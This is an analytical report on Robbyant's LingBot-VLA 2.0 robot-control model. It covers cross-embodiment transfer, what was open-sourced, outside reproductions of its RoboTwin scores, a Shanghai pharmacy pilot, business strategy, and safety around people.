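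In *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*, Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave VLAs descriptions of behaviour that look similar on any robot, such as the path of the gripper or a box drawn around the object. In simulation, gripper paths particularly helped the models transfer to a new body. On real robots, such descriptions improved task progress by 28% for policies pre-trained on simulated data.

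### New robots, with no demonstrations at all

A policy can sometimes control a new arm straight away if it deals only with the gripper's movements. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) trained a policy on a six-jointed UR3 arm, then swapped in a seven-jointed Flexiv arm and kept the scenes the same. Average success on six tasks fell only from 63.9% to 62.2%. The policy didn't use an outside camera, so the swap changed its view less than it would for Robbyant's policies, which use a head camera.

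The test is harder when the gripper and cameras change too. *LAP* tested its model on three arms it had never trained on: a Franka with a new gripper and wrist camera, a YAM arm and a Kinova arm, with 20 trials of two tasks on each. The model's average of over 50% was about twice that of the best comparison model trained on the same recordings, so the advantage came from describing movements in words such as "move forward 5 cm". LAP has been tested this way only on single arms.

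Publicly released models, including π0.5, scored zero on all three arms. Yet π0.5 was pre-trained on many robots, and after post-training it did nearly as well as version 2.0 in Robbyant's tests. So a model can be a useful starting point for a new robot but still be unable to control it without demonstrations. Robbyant's tests measure only how useful a model is as a starting point.

In *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of unseen robot bodies so far. They generated simulated robot arms by varying the number of joints, segment lengths, joint limits and motors, and discarded arms that collided with themselves or couldn't grasp anything. The training data covers about 800,000 arms but only 2,740 hours, less than a twentieth of Robbyant's total.

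Their policy also receives a description of the robot's structure. The software calculates each joint's position and direction of rotation relative to each camera. The description might specify, for example, that the elbow is 40 centimetres to the left of the cup and can only swing towards it. The method needs accurate data on the robot's geometry and camera positions. From Wu and colleagues' description, version 2.0 appears to get no such information and has to infer the robot's structure from the pictures and joint readings.

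| | Unseen simulated arms | Real Franka arm | Real OpenYAM arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | 63.0% | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Similar policy without the joint descriptions | 57.9% | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MolmoAct2 | 14.7% | 14 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| π0.5 | 17.8% | 13 of 20 | Could not run safely |
| LAP | Not tested | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

OmniAct had not trained on either real arm. MolmoAct2, an open model, had a separate version for each, trained on that kind of arm. π0.5 and LAP had trained on the Franka. With 20 trials each, luck could explain OmniAct's lead over MolmoAct2 on the OpenYAM, but not its lead over the policies that scored zero.

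Fan and colleagues also found that the OpenYAM is further from its nearest neighbour in the training data than almost 99% of the training arms are from theirs. It also has a shorter reach than nearly all of them. The joint descriptions made only a 5-point difference on simulated arms, which resembled the training ones, but they seem to have made the difference between success and failure on this unusual arm. LAP scored zero on the OpenYAM despite some success on another YAM arm in earlier tests, so a new gripper or camera set-up may be enough to break a policy that can handle the arm itself.

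The simulated test included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that isn't built for robots. On the three kinds of task it attempted, it succeeded in 41.1% of a small sample of trials, compared with 64.7% for OmniAct and 10.1% for π0.5. It tried other approaches when one failed, and reached 54.8% with twice as many steps. A robot-specific model trained on one arm can evidently do worse on an unfamiliar arm than a general-purpose model that reasons about it from scratch.

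### Does adding more bodies help?

In simulation, its skill usually carries over. When Fan and colleagues trained on half as many arms, success on arms not used in training fell by 6.5 points, and with an eighth as many it fell by 26.8. But the smaller sets also contained fewer recordings, so part of the drop may come from having less data.

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) comes closer to separating the two. The team generated 1,012 simulated walking robots with two, four or six legs, and kept a fifth for testing. Adding new bodies to the training set improved walking on the unseen robots more than adding data from a small, fixed set of bodies did. A policy trained on all the training bodies could score twice as high as one trained on 5% of them. Without further training, the policy also walked on two real robots, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid Unitree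 H1.

The gains levelled off at about 100 bodies for four- and six-legged robots but were still growing for humanoids at the largest number tested. Walking is a different problem from handling objects, and the simulated robots vary more systematically than commercial ones. Still, 20 designs are few by comparison, and they probably don't cover the range of robots that buyers own.

Developers also have to weigh collecting data from more kinds of robot against collecting other data, such as more camera angles. *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (2026) tested a Franka arm on tasks for which it had no demonstrations, only videos of other robots doing them. Without the videos, the arm almost never succeeded. Videos of one other robot from two camera angles helped more than videos of four other robots from a single angle.

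## What is open, and what have outside users been able to reproduce?

Anyone can download LingBot-VLA 2.0, adapt it and sell products that use it, but only Robbyant has the data to repeat the pre-training. Outside researchers came within about four percentage points of Robbyant's score in simulation when they used its post-trained weights. When they did the post-training themselves, they fell more than 30 points short. On a real robot, one outside group found version 2.0 the best of the three models it tried.

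### What Robbyant released

| Part | Available to outsiders? |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained weights, 6 billion parameters | Yes |
| Weights post-trained for the simulated RoboTwin 2.0 tasks | Yes |
| Code for post-training | Yes |
| Weights of the two teachers, LingBot-Depth and DINO-Video | Yes |
| The 60,000 hours of pre-training data | No, apart from some human video that was already public |

The code and both versions of the model are under the Apache-2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. A robot maker could build the model into a closed-source product without paying Robbyant.

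Adapted versions of the model may have stricter licence terms than the original. In *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA*, Hugging Face user EvilYam adapted version 2.0 using a dataset whose licence forbids commercial use, and released the result under that licence. A company that wants to start from an adapted version therefore also has to check the licence of the data used to adapt it.

The technical report by Wu and colleagues links to the code and weights needed to run and adapt the model, but not to a dataset. Robbyant's press release calls the model "fully open-sourced", which is not accurate for the data. Without the training recordings, another laboratory can't pre-train the model on fewer robot bodies, or without human video, to see how much the range of bodies and the video each contribute.

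According to SourcePulse's summary of the project's GitHub page, training the model the way Robbyant did requires four extra sets of weights: Qwen3-VL-4B, the two teachers, and MoGe-2, a model that estimates three-dimensional shape from a single picture. Outsiders can evidently get the teachers, since YccHugAi used both to adapt the model for stacking cubes.

The RoboTwin version appears to be the main addition since the launch. SourcePulse's summary, written four days after the GitHub page went up, mentions only the pre-trained weights, and outside users were testing the RoboTwin weights by October. Other people have uploaded at least ten adapted versions and one compressed version to Hugging Face. As of December 2026, there is no sign of a successor to version 2.0, and researchers were still publishing new results with it in November.

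### Running the model on a consumer graphics card

The saved weights take up 25.5 gigabytes, according to *RoboSeed*. Robbyant stores each weight as a 32-bit (four-byte) number, so the file holds about 6.4 billion weights. The file is slightly too large for an RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory, but converting the weights to 16 bits halves the size and leaves room for camera images and intermediate results. The RoboSeed team ran the model in 16-bit form, but on data-centre cards with much more memory, and didn't measure its peak memory use.

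Robbyant says the model responds in under 130 milliseconds on an RTX 4090. A robot running at 30 steps per second takes about four steps in that time. Since a 50-step chunk lasts 1.67 seconds, the model could produce almost 13 chunks while the robot carries out one.

How this affects the robot depends on the control software. The simplest program stops the arm while the network runs, so the robot stands still about 7% of the time. A better program requests the next chunk while the arm is moving, but by the time that chunk arrives, the picture it is based on is four steps old. An arm moving at 20 centimetres per second travels 2.6 centimetres in that time, so it would jerk backwards if the software started with the first row of the new chunk. Skipping the first four rows avoids this.

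At this speed, the robot's reaction time depends mostly on how many steps of each chunk it carries out before processing new images. The RoboSeed team ran all 50. If an engineer ran only the first ten, the robot could respond to new images three times a second, and the network would still be idle more than half the time.

Robbyant's figure is plausible, but nobody outside the company seems to have published a measurement of the model's speed. Wu and colleagues don't give one in the technical report either. *LingBot-VLA 2.0*, a summary on the DAIR.AI Academy site, gives about 130 milliseconds on an RTX 4090D, a slightly slower version of the RTX 4090 made for the Chinese market. The difference between the cards matters less than whether the time includes preparing the camera images, how many flow steps the network took, and whether 130 milliseconds is an average or a worst case.

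*RoboSeed* proposes a stricter test that sends the model several hundred requests after a warm-up, then reports the time within which it answers 95% of them and its peak memory use. An average can hide occasional long delays, which also affect a moving robot arm. The team had no such measurements for any model it studied, so it left their deployment scores blank.

### Adapting it to a new job

Training needs much more memory than running the model. For each weight, the software also stores a gradient, which gives the direction of the next adjustment, and at least one running average of earlier gradients. At 32 bits per number, the weights, gradients and one set of running averages take up about 77 gigabytes before the computer processes any images.

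Four outside groups have published details of how they post-trained version 2.0. The largest of these projects to use real robots comes from Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HEIR*, recorded people asking a robot for help around the house and trained several models on the recordings.

| | Data | Hardware | Amount of training |
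|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboSeed* | Demonstrations of 50 simulated tasks | Three H200 cards | 50,000 updates of 96 samples |
| Zhang and colleagues | 220 sessions, about 28 hours | Eight cards, type not given | Five passes through the data, 256 samples per update |
| YccHugAi | Two cube-stacking datasets | Two A100 cards with 80 gigabytes each | 20,000 updates |
| EvilYam | 200 demonstrations with a cube | Not given | One pass through the data, 2 samples per update |

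The first three groups used several cards at once, and the H200 and A100 are data-centre hardware. EvilYam reduced the computing needed by training only the action expert, about a third of the network. A small company might therefore run the model on a consumer card but rent larger ones for a few days to train it.

It also has to collect demonstrations. The model may be cheaper to adapt, as Robbyant claims, but none of these groups compared its adaptation cost with version 1.0's.

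### Robbyant's simulated scores, checked by outsiders

Anyone with suitable computers can repeat the RoboTwin 2.0 tests, because they don't require a real robot. On the page for its RoboTwin weights, Robbyant reports average success rates of 93.52% in tidy scenes and 92.80% in scenes with random changes. Version 1.0 scored 88.6% and 86.7% in Robbyant's earlier tests, about five and six points lower.

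The *RoboSeed* team, from several universities and the company Jiangsu Yunmu Intelligent Manufacturing, downloaded the RoboTwin weights and ran 100 trials of each of the 50 tasks in tidy scenes. The policy succeeded in 4,486 of 5,000 trials (89.72%), which is 3.8 points below Robbyant's score but still confirms that the released weights work well on these tasks.

The gap is too large to be due to chance. Robbyant doesn't give the number of trials on the page, but all its scores are whole percentages and many are odd, which fits 100 trials per task. If that is right, each average comes from 5,000 trials, and the 3.8-point difference is about seven times its standard error.

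Most of the gap comes from a few tasks. The two scores were identical on 11 tasks, and the RoboSeed team's was higher on nine. Six tasks account for almost two-thirds of the total shortfall: clicking a bell, clicking an alarm clock, putting a can in a basket, opening a microwave, placing a fan, and moving a stapler onto a pad. The table shows three of these and four others, along with the scores of the policy that the RoboSeed team trained itself:

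| Success rate in tidy scenes (%) | Robbyant's weights, Robbyant's test | Robbyant's weights, RoboSeed's test | RoboSeed's own post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click a bell | 91 | 58 | 18 |
| Put a can in a basket | 85 | 63 | 38 |
| Open a microwave | 99 | 84 | 62 |
| Hand over a block | 99 | 95 | 5 |
| Lift a pot | 100 | 100 | 16 |
| Hang up a mug | 49 | 48 | 44 |
| Grab a roller | 100 | 100 | 100 |
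| *Average of all 50 tasks* | *93.52* | *89.72* | *57.78* |

Because the losses are concentrated in a few tasks, a difference in the test seems a more likely cause than bad weights, which would probably have lowered results on every task. The difference could be, for example, in the simulator version, the starting positions, the numerical precision, or how many steps of each chunk the robot carried out. Small changes may matter a lot in a task like clicking a bell, which requires one accurate touch at the right moment. In the same study, six versions of the ABot-M0 model clicked the bell in at most 57 of 100 tidy-scene trials. The OpenWAM model never missed, so the task is possible in the simulator, though OpenWAM ran through different evaluation code.

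The lower score also makes the improvement over version 1.0 less certain. *FAVR* (2026) describes an outside test of what appears to be version 1.0, which succeeded in 87.12% of RoboTwin trials in tidy scenes and 86.88% in randomised ones. Both figures are close to Robbyant's own. If version 2.0's true score is nearer to 89.72% than to 93.52%, the gain in tidy scenes is between one and three points, at most about half the gain implied by Robbyant's figures. But different laboratories ran the outside tests, and nobody outside Robbyant has run both versions in the same set-up.

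The RoboSeed team didn't test version 2.0 in randomised scenes, so Robbyant's score of 92.80% there remains unchecked. That score is the more useful of the two for judging how the model handles changing conditions. Both scores come from a policy trained on the same 50 tasks it was tested on, so neither measures whether the model can do a new task.

### What happened when outsiders did the training

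The *RoboSeed* team then post-trained its own RoboTwin policy from Robbyant's pre-trained weights, which took 58 hours on three H200 cards (174 GPU-hours). The policy succeeded in 2,889 of 5,000 trials (57.78%), 32 percentage points below the released RoboTwin weights in the same test.

The most obvious difference is the amount of training. Both recipes use 50,000 updates, but Robbyant's reference recipe uses 1,024 samples for each update and the RoboSeed team used 96:

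reference recipe: 1,024 × 50,000 = 51.2 million samples

RoboSeed's run: 96 × 50,000 = 4.8 million samples

The network therefore saw less than a tenth as many samples. Matching the reference recipe's total at 96 samples per update would take about 533,000 updates, or roughly 1,860 GPU-hours at the same speed. That is almost 26 days on three cards. Each H200 processed 32 samples at a time, so a batch of 1,024 would need 32 cards. The software could instead add up the results of many small batches before each update, but this takes longer.

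Too little training is a reasonable explanation, but the run doesn't prove it. The RoboSeed team lists other possible causes, including the smaller batch, the learning-rate schedule, data conversion, teacher set-up and numerical precision. A smaller batch makes each update noisier because it averages over fewer examples, so the two runs could differ even after the same number of samples. Training on 4.8 million samples again in batches of 1,024 could separate the two effects. If the score stayed near 58%, batch size would be an unlikely cause.

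The part of the training loss that measures errors in predicted movements fell from 0.36 to 0.015, and the policy did very well on some tasks, so the training didn't simply fail. The policy grabbed the roller every time and handed over a microphone in 91 of 100 trials, but it handed over a block in only five. Both handovers involve passing an object between the arms, so an inability to coordinate two arms can't fully explain the failures with the block. The team didn't establish the cause.

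Short post-training hurt the results of other models in the study much less. The team post-trained OpenWAM on about 17% of its estimated reference amount, and it succeeded 91.30% of the time in tidy scenes, compared with 94.02% for its developers' weights. The smallest version of ABot-M0 reached 80.76% with no robot pre-training at all, using almost exactly the same number of GPU-hours as LingBot-VLA 2.0 (174). The comparison shows that 60,000 hours of pre-training don't guarantee a good result from a modest amount of post-training. It doesn't show that LingBot's design is worse, because these models differ in their data, inputs and starting weights, and the team trained each version only once.

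Another group had similar trouble, apparently with version 1.0. *Harness VLA* (2026) describes a LingBot-VLA policy that the group post-trained for RoboTwin. On its own, the policy succeeded in 50.4% of randomised trials, compared with the 86.7% that Robbyant reported. Both cases suggest that reusing Robbyant's post-trained weights is much easier than training equally good ones. That matters to a buyer, who needs a policy for a new job and can't download one from Robbyant.

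### A real-robot test outside Robbyant

The strongest outside evidence in favour of version 2.0 comes from Zhang and colleagues' household project. They used a Galaxea R1 Lite, a two-armed robot on a mobile base, and post-trained six models on their recordings. They then tried three of them on 20 pick-and-place tasks, with three trials of each:

| Model | Successes in 60 trials | Average gripper position error on recorded data |
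|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | 41 (68.33%) | 0.73 cm |
| FastWAM | 36 (60.00%) | 0.81 cm |
| π0.5 | 22 (36.67%) | 0.91 cm |

Version 2.0 leads π0.5 by 32 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15 to 49 points if all the trials are treated as independent. In Robbyant's own tabletop tests, version 2.0's average lead over π0.5 was only about 2 points on one robot and 7 on the other. The five-success lead over FastWAM could easily be due to chance.

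However, the two models weren't trained the same way. Zhang and colleagues trained all of LingBot-VLA 2.0, including the part that processes pictures, and gave it recordings of the robot driving around as well as handling objects. For π0.5, they used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving most of the original ones unchanged. They also used 1,344 samples per update for π0.5 and 256 for LingBot. Since they trained both models for five passes through their data, LingBot received at least five times as many updates.

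π0.5 often confused its left and right arms and had trouble grasping objects. More thorough training might have fixed some of this, so the test is good evidence that version 2.0 can learn useful skills on a real robot in another laboratory, but weaker evidence that it is a much better starting point than π0.5.

The project also gives some support to Robbyant's decision to cover more of the body. FastWAM's pre-trained version couldn't control the torso, and it performed poorly when the team retrained it to do so. Version 2.0 already had slots for the torso, so the team didn't need a separate controller to raise and lower it. The robot also moved its base slightly to reach objects at awkward angles. In Robbyant's data, the R1 Lite had three degrees of freedom in its body. Zhang and colleagues used six, three for the torso and three for the base, so at least some of this control was new to the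 model on that robot.

They found that open-source models often failed badly in these household scenes without post-training. They don't give separate results for each model, but they post-trained version 2.0 along with the others, even though Robbyant's pre-training data already included the R1 Lite.

Zhang and colleagues then built version 2.0 into a complete household assistant. One model interpreted the person's request, another planned the steps, a third drove the robot, and LingBot-VLA 2.0 handled the objects. The system fulfilled five of 27 requests.

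That low figure isn't a score for version 2.0 alone. The navigation model succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, or 81.25%. Suppose a request involves driving somewhere, picking something up, driving back and handing it over, and each action is as reliable as in the separate tests:

0.8125 × 0.6833 × 0.8125 × 0.6833 ≈ 0.31

The robot would complete about 31% of such requests even if it always understood the person and planned correctly. Mistakes in understanding and planning would reduce that rate further. Zhang and colleagues also blame the low score largely on errors building up across the system.

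The training settings are detailed enough for another laboratory to follow. But the reported results include only the overall success rate for the 20 tasks, and three trials per task are too few to tell which kinds of object caused trouble.

### Models adapted by individual users

EvilYam adapted version 2.0 to the Galaxea R1 Pro for a robotics competition, the 2026 Embodied Extreme Challenge. The adapted model's page gives the exact version of Robbyant's weights, the amount of data and the training settings. The weights load correctly, and the network produces movements in the right format. But EvilYam writes that the policy has not yet completed a task in the competition's simulator, and warns against treating it as a safe robot controller. So far, the adaptation is useful as a record of how to connect the model to a different action format, with 26 numbers per step instead of 55.

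YccHugAi's cube-stacking policy is for a Unitree G1 humanoid fitted with two grippers. The G1 in Robbyant's pre-training data had jointed hands, so this combination of arms and grippers was new to the model. YccHugAi published weights from four stages of training, code for running them on the real robot, and a final training loss of about 0.11, but no success rate.

YccHugAi's settings also differ from the ones that worked best for Robbyant. The policy predicts absolute joint angles instead of changes in angle, and apparently normalises with percentiles and measures errors with L1. In Robbyant's tests on four other tasks, each of these choices lowered the average score, and predicting absolute angles lowered it by 21 points. Those results may not apply to stacking cubes, and the choices may interact. Anyone with the same robot could download the weights and count how often the cubes stay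 stacked.

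## Where is it being tried, and who wants a shared model for many robots?

The most visible trial of LingBot-VLA 2.0 is in a Shanghai pharmacy, where three kinds of robot fetch and pack medicines that customers order online. Robbyant has also named partners for trials in logistics and industry. No published success rate appears to exist for any of these trials, so they indicate interest in the model but not how well it does the work.

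### A payments group's robot company

Ant Group is best known for the payment service Alipay. An Ant researcher recalled in *蚂蚁的具身智能野心* (降噪NoNoise, 2026) that managers decided in late 2024 that the group would never catch up if it stayed out of robotics. Ant founded Robbyant in Shanghai that December, and many early staff came from Alipay. More than 100 people now work on its "universal brain".

In August 2026, Robbyant, still wholly owned by Ant, confirmed that it was talking to outside investors. Press reports cited in 郑's *蚂蚁灵波回应融资传闻* put the target for the first round at 1.5 billion yuan. An unnamed insider quoted in 钛媒体's *蚂蚁灵波将开启独立融资* explained that Ant's heavy spending on AI was putting pressure on computing budgets.

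Ant also invests in other robotics companies. 降噪NoNoise lists stakes in Galaxea, Astribot and Unitree, whose robots are in version 2.0's training data, and in GenRobot.ai, which supplied some of the human video. Ant has invested in Ti5 Robot, one of the two hardware partners in the July trials. Cooperation from a company that Ant partly owns is weaker evidence of demand than a contract with an unrelated buyer. 降噪NoNoise's list doesn't include Leju, the other hardware partner, or the two customers that Robbyant named.

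### Why give the model away?

降噪NoNoise suggests that Robbyant released its models so that outside developers would use and help improve them. The company has talked about earning money by supplying models to robot makers and other model developers, and perhaps by selling the data tools it built. 江 describes a larger ambition for Robbyant to become the standard layer between hardware and applications, with recordings from working robots used to improve the next version.

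The free Apache-2.0 licence doesn't require users to share those recordings with Robbyant, so the company has to get them from partners who agree to provide them. This helps explain why it runs pilots as well as publishing weights.

Robbyant also kept most of its training data private. Its chief executive, Zhu Xing, argues in 爱范儿's *对话蚂蚁灵波 CEO 朱兴* (2026) that a robotics developer's lasting advantage is its data and its understanding of what good data looks like. Zhu compares this to self-driving cars, where OpenAI or Anthropic couldn't quickly overtake Tesla. If Zhu is right, Robbyant can release the model's weights and still keep what is hardest to copy.

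The strategy has attracted attention on GitHub, where Robbyant's models had nearly 30,000 stars by July, about 2.7 times as many as the next Chinese robotics team in a comparison that 郑 cites. But starring a project takes only one click, so stars are weak evidence that people use the models.

### Cheap robots, expensive set-up

一刻商业 (2026) reports in *蚂蚁灵波拟募资15亿，“具身大脑”的吸引力在提升？* that Unitree has cut the price of a two-legged humanoid to under 30,000 yuan. Getting a robot to do a job can cost far more. A software engineer at a machine-tool factory told 降噪NoNoise that a complete installation would cost two to three million yuan, including the robot, data collection, training and software. The factory would need a different class of machine from Unitree's cheapest, and the engineer didn't separate the hardware cost from the rest. But the engineer said the cost was high because every new task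 requires retraining, which was why the factory approached Robbyant.

For a buyer, the case for a shared model comes down to this:

saving = number of sites × (cost of adapting a specialised model − cost of adapting the shared one)

Suppose a pharmacy chain would spend 200,000 yuan per shop on demonstrations and engineering, and a shared model halves that. The chain would save 10 million yuan over 100 shops, but only 100,000 yuan if it had a single shop. These numbers are invented, because nobody seems to have published real ones for version 2.0.

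Zhu applies the same argument to data, saying a good general model should perform as well with fewer demonstrations, or better with the same number. Zhu concedes that a small, specialised model is a reasonable choice for one fixed job that nobody plans to copy elsewhere.

The range of robot bodies matters commercially because different jobs need different machines. Zhu sees no reason to use the same hardware for heavy lifting and sorting light packages, since some jobs need only a six-jointed arm and others need seven or more joints. A company with several kinds of robot would prefer not to maintain a separate model for each.

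Mitchell (2026), in *Robbyant open-sources robot model for multiple types*, overstates when describing version 2.0 as designed to work on different robots "without retraining". Robbyant itself advertises efficient post-training, so the model must reduce retraining rather than eliminate it.

### The pharmacy

In its July press release, Robbyant named two customers, GuoDa Drugstore and Longsheng Technology, and three areas of work: retail sorting, logistics and industrial automation. The pharmacy trial is the only one that press reports describe in any detail.

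The shop is on Dongjing Road in Pudong, according to 新闻晨报's *国内首个机器人药房如何运作？* (2026). For online orders, the robots collect the medicines from the shelves and pack them for a courier to deliver. 紫牛新闻's *聚焦WAIC｜不改造门店机器人直接上岗，WAIC“镇馆之宝”智慧药房验证“一脑多机”* (2026) adds that GuoDa didn't have to rebuild the shop, and that the robots are especially useful at night, when they can pick medicines for the pharmacist on duty.

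Robbyant showed the same system at the World AI Conference in Shanghai from 17 July. Three robots, from Leju, Galaxea and Robbyant, divided random orders between them. A 紫牛新闻 reporter watched a robot read a simulated prescription and take the right box from the shelf (*聚焦WAIC｜视频｜当机器人开始“抓药”，AI正在接管我们的生意和生活*, 2026).

Robbyant's own robot, the R-2, isn't among the 20 designs listed in the training data, and neither is anything made by Ti5 Robot. If the R-2 contributed no data to pre-training, the pharmacy is one of the few places where version 2.0 controls a robot it wasn't pre-trained on. But Robbyant hasn't said how many demonstrations the R-2 needed, how often it succeeds compared with the other two robots, or whether "one brain" means a single post-trained policy for all three robots or three policies that started from the same weights.

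The only performance figure available comes from 新闻晨报, which reports that the whole process takes less than 90 seconds. It isn't clear whether that time comes from the shop or the exhibition, or how many items were in the order. The figure is also hard to interpret without a success rate, because the robots might save very little work if, for example, one order in five needs help from a pharmacist.

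A competitor has published more. Noematrix, a Shanghai developer, ran a picking robot in a Shenyang branch of the pharmacy chain Shuyu. 经济参考报's *药房“试金” 具身智能商业化冲刺* (2026) reports these results:

| | Robbyant and GuoDa, Shanghai | Noematrix and Shuyu, Shenyang |
|---|---|---|
| Picking success | Not found | 99% |
| Orders sent out correctly | Not found | 100% |
| Time per order | Under 90 seconds | About 2 minutes |
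| Robots | 3 | Number not given |

Even if 99% of picks succeed, a shop with 200 picks a day would have about two failures, and a three-item order would go through without a failed pick 97% of the time (0.99³). Since Noematrix reports that every order was correct when it left, something or someone presumably caught the failures. The newspaper doesn't give the number of orders, so the true rates could be noticeably lower.

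The same article, published on 8 June, casts doubt on 新闻晨报's description of the GuoDa shop as China's first robot pharmacy. By then, a robot from the Chinese manufacturer Galbot was already working in a Beijing pharmacy.

### Since July

In September, Robbyant demonstrated robots picking medicines, sorting parcels, and loading and unloading industrial machines at a conference in Shanghai. Asked why robots still weren't running even small shops, Zhu said they weren't capable enough and cost too much.

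Copying the system from one pharmacy to another is still expensive, which Zhu blames on poor generalisation, since every pharmacy is laid out differently. For now, Zhu advises choosing fairly controlled places and short tasks, because most robots that are ready for use learn by imitation and fail when they meet something that wasn't in the demonstrations. This fits Robbyant's own mobile tests, where performance dropped sharply when conditions changed.

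The same weakness makes pilots valuable to Robbyant. Zhu says recordings of unusual failures will be worth much more than further recordings of success, but that it is still early for robots to collect enough of them while working.

Later announcements addressed gaps in the system without reporting on the pilots:

- In October, Robbyant signed an agreement with the Arab Federation for Digital Economy to promote its robots and models in the Middle East, according to Evertiq's *Robbyant, AFDE sign MoU to advance embodied AI adoption* (2026). This was a memorandum of understanding, not an order.
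- On 10 November it released LingBot-Touch, a model trained on nearly 5,000 hours of touch data and already connected to LingBot-VLA. When a robot hand unscrews a cap, a camera can't easily tell a cap that is loosening from fingers that are slipping. 金融界's *蚂蚁灵波开源触觉基础模型LingBot-Touch，真机测试任务成功率最高提升26个百分点* (2026) reports that touch raised success in real-robot tests by up to 26 percentage points.
- On 27 November it released a mapping model and a navigation model, which 钛媒体's *蚂蚁灵波发布LingBot-Map 2.0，并开源导航模型* describes as ways to stop robots losing track of their position and forgetting routes. A shop robot needs both abilities, and LingBot-VLA 2.0 wasn't designed to provide either over long distances.

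### Why robot makers build their own

Many manufacturers would rather own a model than share one. 江 writes that they don't want to end up just building hardware for another company's model. Galbot develops its own end-to-end model alongside its hardware, and AgiBot has built an open dataset of a million robot recordings and its own operating system. Unitree has a model called UnifoLM-X2-1.0, which the company says let its humanoids fight each other without human control. Robbyant's training data includes data from all three manufacturers' robots, so some of the companies Robbyant hopes to serve are already its competitors.

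A small manufacturer has a strong reason to start from free weights, because it has few sales over which to spread the cost of developing a model. If development costs 100 million yuan, it adds 100,000 yuan to the cost of each robot for a manufacturer that sells 1,000, but only 1,000 yuan for one that sells 100,000. A large manufacturer can afford to develop its own model and keep its customers' data.

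A company that makes both the robot and the model can also choose cameras, motors and training data to suit each other. Robbyant partly accepts this argument, since Zhu justifies the R series by saying that research needs hardware and software together. A manufacturer with only one design may also gain little from other companies' robots, judging by Shi and colleagues' experiment.

The argument against a shared model is weaker for integrators, who install robots from several manufacturers, and for customers who want the option to change supplier. A robot maker's own model is little help with a competitor's machine.

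### The alternatives in late 2026

| Developer | Model | How to get it | Main attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | π0.5 | Public weights | Close to version 2.0 in Robbyant's tests, and widely used by researchers |
| Physical Intelligence | Its latest models | Online service, in a test version since October | Less need for task-specific training, according to the company |
| Nvidia | GR00T N1.7 | Early-access release that allows commercial use | Built for humanoids |
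| Xiaomi | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Open source | Its successor, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, learned from over 100,000 hours of recordings |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini Robotics | No public weights at its launch in 2025 | Builds on Google's general-purpose Gemini models |

The choice of open models is still growing. In November, Huawei Cloud released an open model that predicts how a robot's surroundings will change, according to a headline on ITBear's *蚂蚁灵波具身挑战赛落幕 真机测评决出奖项* (2026).

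Closed developers can charge for access and keep their newest methods from competitors, and investors have valued them highly. 一刻商业 reports that Skild AI, an American developer of robot-control models, reached a valuation of over $14 billion in January, and that Physical Intelligence was seeking a valuation of more than $11 billion in March. A buyer may get a stronger model from a closed developer and avoid the training problems that outside users had with LingBot-VLA.

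The disadvantage is that the buyer depends on the supplier. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the robot needs a reliable connection, and pictures of the workplace have to leave the building. The supplier can also raise its prices or withdraw a model. A pharmacy that runs LingBot-VLA 2.0 on its own graphics card avoids these risks but needs someone who can adapt and maintain it. No published test compares version 2.0 with the newest closed models on the same robots, so a buyer can't tell how much performance they would give up for the extra control.

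### Working near people

Wu and colleagues' technical report on version 2.0 contains no safety evaluation. Across the company's four robot set-ups, the model failed in 168 of 240 trials. Most such failures are probably harmless, such as missing an egg or leaving a drawer shut. But the robot earns points only for the steps it completes, so an arm that misses a bottle can get the same score as one that knocks it onto a person.

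Even if none of the 240 trials caused harm, they would be far too few to establish that the robot is safe. If the chance of a harmful incident is p in each attempt, the chance of seeing none in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still consistent with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence, follows from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

For 240 trials, that is 1.25%, so a shop handling 200 orders a day could still have two or three incidents daily despite such a record. Showing that incidents happen less than once in 100,000 attempts would take about 300,000 incident-free attempts in conditions like the shop's.

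The policy also reacts too slowly to serve as the robot's safety system. A robot that carries out a whole 50-step chunk takes a new picture only about every 1.7 seconds. Safety engineers commonly assume that people approach at 1.6 metres per second, so someone who steps into the robot's path just after one picture could cover 2.7 metres before the next. Running only ten steps reduces this to about half a metre, not counting the distance covered while the network responds. The aisle in Robbyant's September pharmacy demonstration was 80 centimetres wide, so anyone passing the robot would already be within reach of its arms.

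Robots that work near people therefore need safeguards that don't depend on the policy, such as a scanner that stops the motors when someone comes close, or joints that limit how hard the arm can push. 紫牛新闻 reports that the pharmacy robots share the shop with staff and customers, but doesn't describe their safeguards.

International standards take a similar approach. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes rules for people and robots sharing a workspace. The standard covers requirements such as speed, distance, contact force and reliable stopping, and applies to the robot and its installation rather than to a neural network's outputs. An engineer can then treat the policy as unreliable and limit the damage it can do. But the standard is designed for industrial settings, which differ from a pharmacy, and cutting the power can make two-legged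 robots fall over. A separate standard for robots that have to balance, ISO 25785-1, was still in development in 2025.

A robot with limits on its speed and force can still cause harm, for example by putting a hot pan next to a child or packing the wrong medicine. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark (2025) uses hospital injury reports and pictures of real scenes to test whether a model recognises dangerous situations. *SafeVLA* (2025) describes a way to penalise unsafe behaviour, such as hitting fragile objects, while training a policy in simulation. Both address the model's choices, but neither replaces trials of the finished robot where it will work.

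Learned policies can also be dangerous on an unfamiliar robot, as Fan and colleagues found with π0.5. When moving the model to a new robot, it is safer to begin at low speed, with nobody in reach and a person ready to stop it. For a trial in a shop, the most useful figures would be collisions, emergency stops and human interventions per hour of work, but Robbyant doesn't appear to have published any of them.
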